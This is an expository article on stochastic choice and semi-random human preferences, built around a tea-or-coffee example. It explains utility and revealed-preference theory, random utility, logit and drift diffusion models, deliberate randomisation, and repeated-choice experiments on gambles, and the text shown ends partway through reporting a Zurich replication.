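# Human whims and semi-random preferences, and what they mean for predicting and modelling behaviour

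## What a whim is and what the utility-maximising model assumes

Suppose Marta chooses between tea and coffee on twenty mornings. Both are free and equally easy to make. She has tea on thirteen mornings and coffee on seven, in no order her flatmate can detect. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice, which means that a person chooses different options on different occasions from the same set. If Marta goes on to have tea on about thirteen of every twenty mornings, her preference is semi-random, meaning that nobody can predict it on any one occasion, but its frequencies over many occasions follow a pattern.

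Switching of this kind is hard to explain with the model of a person used in most of economics and much of decision theory. In that model, a person has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers, and she chooses the option with the highest number. If her utility function is fixed and gives two drinks different numbers, she will choose the same one of the two every morning.

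### Completeness, transitivity and stability

Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, and held that people choose whatever gives them the most of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and said that social scientists should make do with rankings (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Economists then took rankings as basic and derived utility numbers from them. A preference in this sense always compares two things. According to Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012), "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" has no meaning until the speaker adds what she prefers it to.

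Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, Marta either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Border describes a choice between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr about which he may have no feeling at all, and he distinguishes this from indifference, which is itself a feeling about how the two compare. Reflection settles some of these comparisons, but others may never be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

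Transitivity means that if Marta ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as juice, she ranks tea at least as high as juice. When the menu is finite, a complete and transitive ranking always has a utility function. One way to build it is to give each drink the number of drinks on the menu that it is at least as good as, including itself. If Marta puts tea first, coffee second and juice last, they get 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work as well, since only their order matters. An economist who wants the size of the utility difference between two options to represent strength of preference needs more than the ranking, for example Marta's choices among lotteries with the drinks as prizes.

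Limited senses can already make indifference intransitive. Suppose Marta is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between adjacent cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to repair the model, in which she prefers A to B only if u(A) − u(B) exceeds a fixed threshold δ, the just noticeable difference.

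The third assumption is stability, which means that preferences stay the same over time. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, notes that economists traditionally treat preferences as fixed. Completeness and transitivity describe a ranking at one moment. Marta's ranking may well satisfy both on each of the twenty mornings, so her switching violates only stability.

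The distinction matters for interpreting data because unstable preferences can look intransitive. Suppose that Marta ranks her drinks tea, coffee, juice on Monday; coffee, juice, tea on Tuesday; and juice, tea, coffee on Wednesday. A researcher who offers her one pair a day may see her choose tea over coffee, then coffee over juice, then juice over tea. Pooled, these choices form a circle, although each day's ranking is transitive. The standard argument against intransitive preferences is that they cost money. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can keep trading around the circle forever, paying each time. A dealer could not do this to Marta within a single day.

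### Reading preferences off choices

Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so economists infer it from what people choose. Border's version of the principle of revealed preference is roughly that if Marta chooses x when she could have had y, an observer may infer that she likes x at least as much as y. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the approach in 1938, wanted to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether, but most economists did not go that far.

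The inference requires choices to be consistent in the sense given by the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* states a strict version: if Marta chose x when y was available, she may not choose y on another occasion when x is available. Choosing tea once and coffee once, with both available each time, breaks this rule. A more lenient version lets the "choice" from a menu be a set of several options. Tea and coffee then both belong to Marta's chosen set, so they tie and her switching does not violate the axiom. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, interpret such a set as the options that a person chooses "under certain additional circumstances that are not part of the model". But an economist who attributes all the switching to circumstances outside the model cannot explain on which mornings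 Marta chooses coffee, or why she did so on seven mornings rather than two.

The tie can also be tested. If Marta prefers tea with five pence to tea alone, and tea ties with coffee, transitivity requires her to prefer tea with five pence to coffee every morning. If she still has coffee on some mornings when tea comes with the money, the drinks did not tie on those mornings. The bonus has to be large enough for her to care. If her threshold for noticing a difference is δ, coffee may be better by as much as δ without her noticing, so only a bonus worth more than 2δ is sure to make her choose tea.

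It is also unclear what counts as one observation. Border imagines having a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday from the same cafeteria, and asks whether these are three choices from a fixed menu or a single choice of a sequence. Marta may like variety and be carrying out a plan for the month. In the extreme case, a whole life is one choice of a very detailed plan, from which, Border says, an observer can infer almost nothing useful. Calling Marta either consistent or inconsistent therefore requires assuming that she faced the same choice on each of the twenty mornings.

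### Maximising, and behaving as if one maximised

"People maximise utility" can be a claim about what happens in Marta's head: she values tea and coffee on a common scale and takes whichever comes out higher. It can also mean only that her choices follow the pattern such a procedure would produce. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defend the second reading and hold that standard economics does not cover mental processes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as states of mind. He argues that what a student chooses to study depends on what she believes the course will lead to as well as on what she wants, so her choice alone does not establish what she prefers. Neither reading requires people to be selfish. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, distinguishes rankings by expected benefit to oneself from rankings that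 represent choices, and rejects the first as a definition of preference.

Rubinstein and Salant describe an extreme case in which a person behaves as if she were maximising the opposite of what she wants. She has a clear notion of what makes her happy, and we can even measure it, but a fault in her "operating system" makes her always choose the option that makes her least happy. Her choices are perfectly consistent, so a utility function fits them, for instance her happiness score with the sign reversed.

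If Marta had chosen tea on all twenty mornings, her record would have fitted the "as if" claim but left the mental claim open, because she could have drunk tea from habit without weighing anything. Her actual split of thirteen and seven counts against the simplest form of the "as if" claim, in which she has one fixed utility function and no ties. It does not count against the idea behind random utility models, that she values the drinks afresh each morning and the values vary slightly.

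### Whims and what resembles them

A whim is a short-lived shift in what a person wants, with no new information or lasting change of taste behind it. Marta wants coffee one morning, and tea would disappoint her, but by the next morning the wish has gone. A whim can still have a cause, such as a bad night's sleep or low blood sugar, which is associated with changes in eating.

Indifference looks the same from outside. *Picking and Choosing*, by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, defines choosing as taking an option where the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). Where there are no such differences, one can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985) gives the example of a guest offered a bowl of sweets that look identical to her. She may have one and would rather have one than none, so she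 has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take a particular one. According to Stone's *The Concept of Picking* (2011), a causal process unrelated to reasons then determines which option a person takes. Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking need not be trivial, since important options can be evenly balanced too.

Marta's wants stay the same if she is merely picking on all twenty mornings, but change if she has whims. Offering her five pence to take the other drink distinguishes the two cases. She accepts if she is merely picking, but refuses if she has a whim for coffee that is worth more than five pence to her.

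A slip is a failure to carry out an intention. Marta, half asleep, wants tea but opens the wrong tin and spoons out coffee. If someone points out the mistake in time, she puts the coffee back.

New information can change which option a person prefers without changing her basic values. Suppose Marta cares only about being alert at nine o'clock, which she values at 10, against 0 for being drowsy. She believes that tea works with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.7, so tea has an expected utility of 8 and coffee 7, and she drinks tea. Then her flatmate mentions that the tea is decaffeinated. The probability for tea falls to 0.2 and its expected utility to 2, so Marta switches to coffee. Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change works this way. A person can also learn something from the options themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays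 at a friend's house when the choice is between tea and going home, but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but he has learned something about his friend from the second offer.

A whim differs from a lasting change of taste only in how long it lasts. If Marta goes off coffee in March and never returns to it, the change is a lasting one. But on the first morning an observer cannot tell whether it is a whim, and Marta may not know either. The boundary is also vague, since a two-week craze for green tea could count as either.

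Weakness of will involves acting against your own judgement. Marta's doctor has advised her against coffee and she agrees, but she pours one anyway, still judging that tea would be better. A whim doesn't have to involve this conflict, though a sudden wish for coffee may well be what makes her break her resolution.

The flatmate's notebook records all of these mornings as "coffee". To an analyst with only the notebook and a model that assumes one fixed ranking, they are all decision noise, meaning variation in choice that a given model doesn't explain, whatever its cause.

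### Three senses of "unpredictable"

How predictable Marta's choices are depends first on what the observer knows. A flatmate who knows only the totals does best to guess "tea" every time, which would have been right on thirteen of the twenty mornings, or 65 per cent. But Marta may simply take whichever tin is in front, like the man in another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples who appears to prefer one job candidate to another but is only taking whichever file is on top. If so, a flatmate who noted the position of the tins could predict her choice every morning, even though Marta's behaviour would be the same.

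A stricter sense is that a choice can't be predicted even from everything we can now measure. Suppose a researcher records the tins, Marta's sleep, her blood sugar and her brain activity, and the best forecast from all this is right on eighteen of twenty mornings. Her choices on the other two are unpredictable with present instruments and knowledge, but next year's instruments may make them predictable.

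In the third and strictest sense, a choice is unpredictable in principle. Even a complete description of Marta and her surroundings, with all the laws of nature, would not be enough to predict what she drinks. Behavioural experiments can provide evidence about the first two senses only. An experimenter can add measurements and watch the unexplained part shrink, but whatever remains may have a cause that the experimenter did not measure. Irregular choices do not show that behaviour is unpredictable in principle either, because a computer's random-number generator follows a fixed rule and still produces sequences that look patternless to anyone who lacks the starting value. The third sense makes no practical difference to somebody who wants to forecast Marta's breakfast or learn from it what she likes.

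Researchers therefore need to find out how much of a person's switching between repeated choices they can trace to something measurable. They also need to find out whether the rest is regular enough that a utility function, with or without a random element, still describes what she wants.

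## Mathematical models of choices that vary

Three kinds of model can account for Marta choosing tea on thirteen mornings and coffee on seven, whereas a fixed ranking without ties would predict the same drink every time. Her preference may change from morning to morning, she may have a stable preference but make mistakes in acting on it, or she may vary her choice on purpose. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) sort the literature this way and note that most existing models assume either changing preferences or mistakes.

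### Preferences that change between occasions

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value on any one occasion is a fixed average plus a random deviation. Suppose that tea is worth v(T) to Marta on average and coffee v(C), that each drink gets a new, independent deviation every morning from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that she takes whichever drink is worth more that day. The difference between two such deviations has standard deviation σ√2, so

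P(tea) = Φ( (v(T) − v(C)) / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Marta's 65 per cent corresponds to an average advantage for tea of about 0.54σ. The value of a single drink typically swings by nearly twice the average difference between the two drinks.

Thurstone's is a random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility and part of that utility varies by chance. The general version has a probability distribution μ over whole utility functions, and the probability of choosing x from a menu A is

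P(x from A) = μ(all utility functions that give x the highest number in A).

The deviations need not be normally distributed, and those of different options may be related. Marta then has a whim for coffee on a morning when she draws a utility function that ranks coffee highest.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this idea to lotteries in *Random expected utility* (2006). Every utility function in their distribution values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They proved that choice frequencies fit such a model if and only if they meet four conditions:

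- Adding lotteries to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there.
- A person never chooses a blend of other options on the menu. If Marta can have tea or coffee outright, she won't choose a coin toss between them, since its expected utility lies halfway between theirs and cannot beat the better one.
- Diluting every option in the same way changes nothing. If each drink on the menu becomes a 30 per cent chance of that drink and a 70 per cent chance of juice, the frequencies stay as they were.
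- Small changes in the proportions of a mixture do not make the frequencies jump.

These conditions are necessary and sufficient, so a researcher who finds one violated can reject every model of this type, whatever its distribution of utility functions.

### Fixed preferences and noisy execution

The simplest model of mistakes is a tremble, in which Marta takes her favourite drink with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. She therefore errs as often when she strongly prefers tea as when she barely prefers it. That is hard to believe, and most models make errors rarer as the preference gets stronger.

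In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight w, and that a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu:

P(x from A) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all y in A).

If the weight of x is e^(u(x)/s), where u(x) is its utility, this becomes the logit rule. For two drinks it simplifies to

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(T) − u(C))/s)).

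The number s is the noise scale. When it is very large, Marta's choices are close to coin tosses, and when it is close to zero, she almost always takes the better drink. With a noise scale of 1, the probability of choosing the better option is 0.50 for a utility gap of 0, 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. A larger gap, meaning a stronger preference, therefore predicts more consistent choices. Marta's 65 per cent implies a gap of ln(13/7), or about 0.62. If she chooses each drink equally often once coffee comes with five pence, that offer is her indifference point, and five pence is worth 0.62 units to her.

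Luce's rule can be read as a model of mistakes, but a random utility model gives exactly the same formula if the deviations follow the type I extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) describes this distribution and the normal as by far the most widely used. Fitting a logit model to Marta's morning choices therefore does not show whether she wanted coffee on the seven mornings she chose it or wanted tea and chose coffee by mistake.

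### How often two answers should disagree

Suppose Marta chooses tea with probability p and coffee otherwise, independently each time. She has tea and then coffee with probability p(1 − p), and coffee and then tea with probability (1 − p)p. The probability that two choices differ is the sum, 2p(1 − p).

For utility gaps of 0, 1 and 3, this gives contradiction rates of 0.50, 0.39 and 0.09. A person with a gap of 1 has a definite preference and picks the better option almost three times in four, but she still contradicts herself in about two out of five pairs of choices. At p = 0.65, Marta's rate is 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.50, which she would reach by tossing a coin.

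The formula applies to one question at a time. If half the questions in an experiment have p = 0.50 and half have p = 0.95, the average disagreement rate is about 0.30, although the rate is 0.50 for the near-ties and about 0.10 for the easy decisions. The formula also requires each answer to be independent of the last. If Marta remembers yesterday's answer and repeats it, she will disagree with herself less often than 2p(1 − p), and if she likes variety she will do so more often. Someone who strictly alternates between two options has p = 0.50 but changes their answer every time instead of half the time.

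### Drift diffusion

The drift diffusion model describes how a choice comes about and how long it takes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues class it with the models of mistakes. Marta gathers evidence about which drink she would rather have, and stops when the evidence is one-sided enough:

1. A running total starts at 0, midway between an upper boundary +B, which stands for tea, and a lower boundary −B, which stands for coffee.
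2. In each short interval Δt, the total changes by v·Δt + σ·√Δt·Z. The drift v is the average pull towards tea and is proportional to the utility gap, so v = k(u(T) − u(C)). Z is a new draw from a standard normal distribution, and represents whatever happens to cross her mind, such as a bitter cup last week.
3. The total keeps changing until it reaches a boundary, and Marta takes the corresponding drink.
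4. Her response time is the time this took plus a remainder for seeing the tins and moving her hand.

When the intervals become very short, the probability of tea and the average decision time are

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/σ²)) and average time = (B/v)·tanh(vB/σ²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With no drift the average time is B²/σ². The formula for P(tea) is the logit rule again, with a noise scale of σ²/(2kB).

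With B = σ = 1 and k = ½, utility gaps of 0, 1 and 3 again give probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95, and the average decision times are 1.00, 0.92 and 0.60 seconds. Slow decisions tend to be between options of nearly equal utility, so response time gives a second measure of strength of preference.

The model also explains why the amount of noise in a person's choices can change. If Marta is more careful and doubles B, then at a gap of 1 she chooses the better drink 88 per cent of the time rather than 73, but takes about 3.0 seconds instead of 0.92. Habit can shift the starting point. Suppose she has no preference but starts halfway to the tea boundary. She will have tea on 75 per cent of mornings, and anyone applying the plain logit rule would conclude that she prefers it. Her response times would reveal the bias, because her tea choices would take 0.58 seconds on average and her coffee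 choices 1.25.

### Randomising on purpose

Suppose Marta has one concert ticket to give to a flatmate, either Anna or Ben. She likes them equally and would rather toss a coin than give the ticket directly to either one. This preference is inconsistent with expected utility theory, in which the utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes and so cannot exceed both. Preferences over lotteries that favour mixing equally ranked options are called convex, and the economist Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that a person who has them has a good reason to choose at random.

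Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned this into a general model. From a menu A, Marta can reach any lottery that she could create by randomising among the options, a set written co(A). She sets her choice probabilities so that the resulting lottery, ρ(A), is at least as good as every other lottery in that set:

ρ(A) ≿ q for every q in co(A).

The model assumes that a person doesn't enjoy randomising for its own sake and cares only about the chances of the final outcomes. It also requires that she prefers lottery p to lottery q whenever p dominates q, meaning that p gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some. If her preferences follow expected utility, she gains nothing by randomising and will vary her choices only to break ties.

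In a more specific version, which they call Cautious Stochastic Choice, a person has a set W of utility functions and does not know which to use. She asks what sum of money for certain would be as good as the lottery according to each function, and takes the lowest answer as the lottery's value:

V(p) = the smallest value of v⁻¹(E_p[v]) over all v in W.

Here E_p[v] is the expected utility of p under v, and v⁻¹ converts it back into money. Suppose lottery p is worth £20 and lottery q £28 under one utility function, and the reverse under another. The cautious value of each lottery is the lower of its two values, £20. A fifty-fifty mixture is worth between £20 and £28 under both functions, so its lowest value is above £20 and she strictly prefers to mix. In a random utility model she would use only one of the functions on each occasion.

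Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a third formula in 2015, in which the person chooses probabilities p(x) to maximise the sum of p(x)u(x) − c(p(x)) over the menu. The function c is strictly convex, so it penalises putting all the probability on one option. If c(p) = s·p·ln p and the menu has two drinks, the best p for tea satisfies u(T) − u(C) = s·ln(p/(1 − p)), and solving for p gives the logit rule again. A good fit between the logit rule and Marta's morning choices therefore doesn't show whether they vary because of whims, slips or deliberate randomisation.

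### Patterns that the models rule out

Models with randomness in them still restrict how often each option can be chosen, so some patterns of behaviour would contradict them. Choices from larger menus are especially useful because they can distinguish between explanations that give the same predictions for choices between two options.

Regularity is the condition that removing options from a menu never lowers the probability of choosing any remaining option. All random utility models satisfy it. If coffee has the highest utility of three drinks on a given morning, it still has the highest utility when juice runs out. The logit rule also satisfies regularity, however the rule is interpreted, and so does the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. But in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person who randomises for any reason other than indifference must violate regularity on some menu.

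The concert ticket illustrates their proof. Marta can give the ticket to Anna, give it to Ben, or enter it in a raffle that gives each of them a 49.5 per cent chance and loses the ticket 1 per cent of the time. With all three options available, she ignores the raffle and tosses a coin, so she picks Anna half the time. If Ben leaves town and can receive the ticket only through the raffle, Marta can no longer use the coin. She then almost always chooses the raffle, and the probability that she picks Anna directly falls from one half to nearly zero. Removing one option has made her less likely to choose one of the others. Anna and Ben are complements, since choosing Anna half the time appeals to Marta only if Ben gets the other half.

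Luce's rule imposes a stronger condition, independence from irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two options' probabilities is w(x)/w(y), so it must be the same on every menu that contains both. In the standard counterexample, a commuter travels by car half the time and by red bus half the time. A new blue bus is identical to the red one apart from its colour, and he takes the two buses equally often. Since the ratio of car to red bus has to stay at one to one, the rule gives each option a probability of one third. One would expect him to keep driving half the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time. A random utility model can produce this if the two buses' values rise and fall together, instead of each having its own independent noise. On half the mornings he then wants the car, and on the other half he wants a bus and picks either.

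Stochastic transitivity extends the idea of a consistent ranking to choice frequencies. The weak form requires that if Marta chooses tea over coffee at least half the time, and coffee over juice at least half the time, she also chooses tea over juice at least half the time. The strong form requires the tea-over-juice frequency to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. The logit rule satisfies the strong form because differences in utility add up. If tea's utility is 1 higher than coffee's and coffee's is 2 higher than juice's, tea's is 3 higher than juice's, and the probabilities of choosing the higher-utility drink in these three pairs are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

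Random utility models don't always satisfy even the weak form. Suppose Marta's three rankings from earlier (tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; juice, tea, coffee) are equally common. She then chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each two thirds of the time. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of these three comparisons, so under a mixture of such rankings the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2. If each were 80 per cent, they would add up to 2.4, and no such mixture could explain them.

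The models also make different predictions about plainly worse options. Five pence was worth 0.62 units to Marta, so if she is offered the same tea with or without five pence, the logit rule with a noise scale of 1 predicts that she will turn down the money 35 per cent of the time, exactly as often as she turns down tea for coffee. Thurstone's model with independent deviations also predicts that she will sometimes turn it down. But if every utility function in her distribution gives more money a higher number, she never does. She never does in the deliberate model either, because tea with money dominates tea without. A defender of noisy execution can reasonably reply that pairs that are easier to compare should have less noise, but must then say in advance which pairs those are.

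Asking the same question again immediately can also help tell the models apart, although their formulas do not specify how long a random draw lasts. If Marta's whims last a whole morning, she should give the same answer a minute later. If she makes a new error at each decision, her answers a minute apart should disagree as often as answers a week apart, unless she remembers and repeats the first one. If she randomises deliberately, she may switch even when she knows that the question is the same. For example, if an experimenter asks three times and then gives her one of her choices at random, she can create a lottery by choosing tea twice and coffee once. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which people did switch under these conditions.

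The cautious model's utility functions assign different values to risky options but the same value to a certain sum of money, so caution lowers the value of lotteries but not of certain sums. If the set of utility functions is finite, the model also predicts that a person will strictly want to randomise in some choices if and only if she gives certainty more weight in some choices than expected utility allows.

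### When added noise misranks people

Where economists add randomness to a model also affects what they conclude about people's preferences. To measure risk aversion, they commonly assume a family of utility functions with one parameter and add independent noise to the utility of each gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester found that this method can make a more cautious person appear less cautious.

Their main example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), or log m when ω is 1, and a higher ω means more risk aversion. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble and everyone else prefers the $5. The probability of taking the gamble should therefore keep falling as ω rises. Under the logit rule, it falls only until ω reaches 0.75, then rises. The table compares this with a model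 in which the noise changes ω itself. Both use a noise scale of 1.

| Risk aversion ω | Chance of taking the gamble, noise added to utility | Chance of taking the gamble, noise added to ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

When a model adds noise to utility, someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a risk aversion (ω) of either 0.32 or 2. Someone with an ω of 5 gambles twice as often as someone with an ω of 0.75, so an economist who ranked their risk aversion by how often they gambled would get the order wrong.

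The cause is the units of utility. At an ω of 0, the utilities of $1 and $60 are 59 units apart, but at an ω of 5 they are only a quarter of a unit apart. The noise stays the same size, so it outweighs the difference and the predicted choices move towards fifty-fifty. The very cautious person's preferences don't justify this prediction. Multiplying all her utilities by a hundred would leave her ranking of gambles unchanged, but the logit rule would then predict almost perfect consistency.

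Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem is general for this family of utility functions and for another common one. For any two gambles where one is riskier and neither dominates, there is a level of ω above which the predicted probability of taking the riskier one rises with ω. Multiplying the payoffs makes the problem worse, because it moves that level down towards the ω at which the person is indifferent. When they reanalysed choices by 253 people from an earlier experiment, the model with noise added to utility gave an average ω of 0.66, against 0.75 with noise added to ω. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Models of preferences about delayed payments can have the same fault in theory, but there the two estimates were almost identical, at 0.27 and 0.26.

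They recommend adding the noise to ω, the person's level of caution, which makes this a model of varying preferences. On each occasion the person is a little more or less cautious than usual and chooses accordingly. The probability of gambling then always falls as average caution rises.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but think it goes too far, because strength of preference need not grow with risk aversion. For example, a moderately cautious person clearly prefers an even chance of $1 or $10 to a gamble that replaces the $10 with an even chance of $5 or $15. An extremely cautious person considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is $1 in both gambles, so she is close to indifferent. If people choose less consistently when they are nearly indifferent, she should choose less consistently than the moderately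 cautious person, and a model that rules this out fails to account for the strength of her preference.

This argument does not justify the logit rule in the $5 example. At an ω of 0.75, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain $1.93, so the safe option is better by $3.07. At an ω of 2, it is better by $3.89. The gap between the options therefore grows in money but shrinks in utility units, from 1.27 to 0.70. Keffert and Schweizer propose measuring the gap in money before adding noise. Letting the amount of noise differ from person to person also helps. When they fitted the usual model to data from the same experiment with one noise level for everyone, the individual estimates of risk aversion were compressed into a narrow range. With a separate noise level for each person, most of the individual estimates agreed with those from the alternative models.

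## Experiments that ask the same person the same question again

Marta may not face the same choice on all twenty mornings, since yesterday's coffee can affect what she wants today. Experimenters avoid much of this problem by asking about gambles for money. They keep the amounts and probabilities the same each time and give subjects no results until the end. They typically pay for only one answer, drawn at random, so nobody can collect a variety of prizes by varying their answers. Many people still give different answers when asked the same question again.

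*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between. Many of them gave different answers to the same question. John Hey and Chris Orme also found this with gambles in 1994. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had reported in 1951 that people are less consistent when the options are closer in value, as most models of noisy choice predict.

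Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that most of the apparent intransitivity in experiments like those in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* is consistent with preferences that change between occasions but are transitive on each one, like Marta's three rotating rankings.

### Three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva wanted to find out why people give different answers to the same question. They asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles ten questions about gambles on a four-sided die, with payoffs in tokens worth five cents each. Four questions were hard because neither gamble was clearly better. In one of these, the first gamble paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Three questions were easy, such as the choice between a gamble that paid 23 or 30 tokens and one that usually paid 5. In the remaining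 three, one option dominated the other, for example 103 tokens for certain against 98.

In the first part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. Ninety per cent of the subjects gave different answers to at least one question, though some of them varied on only one. On each hard question, between 39 and 51 per cent of subjects varied, compared with at most 6 per cent on any other question. If everybody had answered a hard question by tossing a coin, about 75 per cent would have varied, because three tosses agree only a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* and found that in more than 78 per cent of cases a subject gave the same answer all three times.

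In a later part, the experimenters asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling the subjects they would. Of the subjects, 71 per cent still varied their answers. A whim that lasts all morning cannot explain this, and neither can a drift diffusion process in which a person stops gathering evidence once she has decided. Under either explanation, people should vary their answers only when the repetitions are far apart. That pattern fitted 23 per cent of the subjects. Another 61 per cent varied in both parts but never on a question with a dominated option, as models of deliberate randomisation allow, and 6 per cent never varied. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could still explain the switching if people draw a new utility function for every answer.

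Each question appeared a fourth time in the first part, with the extra option of paying one token to have the computer pick one of the two gambles at random. Twenty-nine per cent of the subjects chose this option at least once, mostly on hard questions. Someone who maximises expected utility on each occasion would not pay for it.

Response times suggest that people planned their answers to questions repeated in a row. When the question was hard, the median subject took seven seconds to answer it the first time and two seconds each time after that, about as long as it took to move the mouse and click. When the repetitions were far apart, the median times were ten, seven and six seconds.

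At the end, the experimenters asked subjects who had given different answers in a row why they had done so, and two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies. The assistants agreed on how to classify 52 of these subjects' replies. Of those 52 subjects, 41 said they had varied their answers on purpose, six had changed their minds about which gamble was better, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. The usual reason for varying on purpose was to hedge or diversify. One subject wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options."

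This is a strange reason, because the subjects could not hold both gambles at once. Someone who chose A twice and B once had a two-thirds chance of getting A if the computer selected one of those three rounds for payment. Such a mixture can be better than either gamble in the cautious model from the previous section, but not under expected utility. Some subjects may have carried over a habit from situations in which spreading bets does reduce risk.

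To test whether confusion or low stakes explained the result, Agranov and Ortoleva put one of the hard questions to 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, who are unusually good at mathematics. They raised the stakes tenfold, so that a subject could win $45, and again asked the question three times in a row. Thirteen of the students (50 per cent) changed their answers, close to the 45 per cent who had done so on that question in Los Angeles.

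The experimenters also asked two questions without gambles. Students knew that they would be asked the same question three times, and the experimenters paid only some of the students. In one experiment, 47 students chose to receive either $12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks. Sixteen (34 per cent) changed their answer at least once. In the other, 57 students chose either to give themselves and two strangers $13 each, or to take $17 and give one stranger $27 and the other $1. Twenty-four (42 per cent) changed their answer at least once.

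The cautious model predicts that people who randomise deliberately will give certainty extra weight. Subjects who gave it extra weight were more likely to vary their answers, but the correlations were only 0.19 for spaced repetitions, which could easily be chance, and 0.22 for repetitions in a row. Only a quarter of the subjects gave certainty extra weight on the questions that tested for it, although 71 per cent varied their answers when questions were repeated in a row. This gap is compatible with the model, since the extra weight need not appear at every range of prizes, but the support for the model is weak.

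Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* reports a replication that also tracked the computer mouse. In it, 84 per cent of participants varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart, and 65 per cent did when they came in a row. The path of the mouse towards the chosen gamble bends more when a person is torn between the two options. When the repetitions came in a row, the path straightened after the first answer, but it did not when they were far apart. Adamo and Coricelli take this as evidence that people plan their answers in the first case and gradually balance them in the second. However, 24 per cent of participants also varied their answers on spaced questions in which one gamble dominated the other, so they chose the plainly worse gamble at least once. The models of deliberate randomisation rule this out.

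### The gap between the options

Agranov and Ortoleva also concluded that a question's difficulty depends on more than how close the options are in value. In their regressions, the label "hard" strongly predicted who would vary their answers, while the difference in expected utility added little. If they were right, this would count against the drift diffusion model and most other models of noisy choice.

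Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a confound in the design. The two gambles differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens in easy questions and by at most 7.25 in hard ones, and no question fell in between. Labelling a question easy or hard therefore gave almost the same information as the size of the gap, so a regression containing both could not separate their effects. In a pilot study, Agranov and Ortoleva had classed questions as easy if most people gave the same answer quickly, and as hard if people were slow and divided. Slow, divided answers are expected when preferences are weak, so this way of selecting questions made the confound likely. Psychologists have long known that people make more errors and take longer when they compare two lines of similar length or two lights of similar brightness, and later experiments found the same for gambles.

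To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran the first of three experiments. They say they preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data. They gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, four times each and never twice in a row. Seven pairs came from the earlier experiment, and most of the other 30 had intermediate gaps. They used another 20 pairs, each shown once, to estimate a utility function for every student, so they could measure strength of preference without using the answers they wanted to explain.

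All but three students varied on at least one pair, but students gave the same answer all four times in 81 per cent of cases. They varied half the time on the hard pairs, 16 per cent of the time on the new pairs and 1 per cent of the time on the easy pairs. Students also answered more consistently when the estimated utility gap between the options was larger, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs.

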